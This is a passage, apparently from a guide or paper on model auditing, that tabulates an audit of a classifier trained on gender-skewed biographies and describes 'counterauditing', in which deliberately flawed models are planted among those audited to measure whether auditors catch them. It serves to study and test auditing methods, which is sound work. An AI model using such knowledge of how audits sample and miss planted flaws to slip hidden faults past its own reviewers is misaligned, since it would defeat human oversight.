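|---|---|
| Data used | Labelled biographies of male professors and female nurses; unlabelled general text; no labelled exceptions |
| Cues considered | 67 features above the threshold, of which reviewers judged 55 irrelevant, many of them for pronouns and names; the reviewers knew that the dataset was about gender |
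| Results on planted cases | One cue-trained classifier, correctly flagged; no clean classifier audited, so no false-alarm rate |
| Not examined | Features below the threshold; the 1 to 15 percent of variance that the autoencoders failed to reproduce |

Auditors are most likely to lack the third entry. Denain and Steinhardt call the remedy *counterauditing*, which means planting faulty models among those to be audited and checking that the auditors find them. The planted cues should resemble those that might occur in the real model, and the set should include clean models. The set also needs to be large enough, since finding 10 out of 10 planted shortcuts supports a hit rate of at least 74 percent with 95 percent confidence, and supporting at least 90 percent takes 29 out of 29.

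The last entry should also name the layers the auditor skipped and any combination of cue and label that never appeared in the data, such as male nurses.
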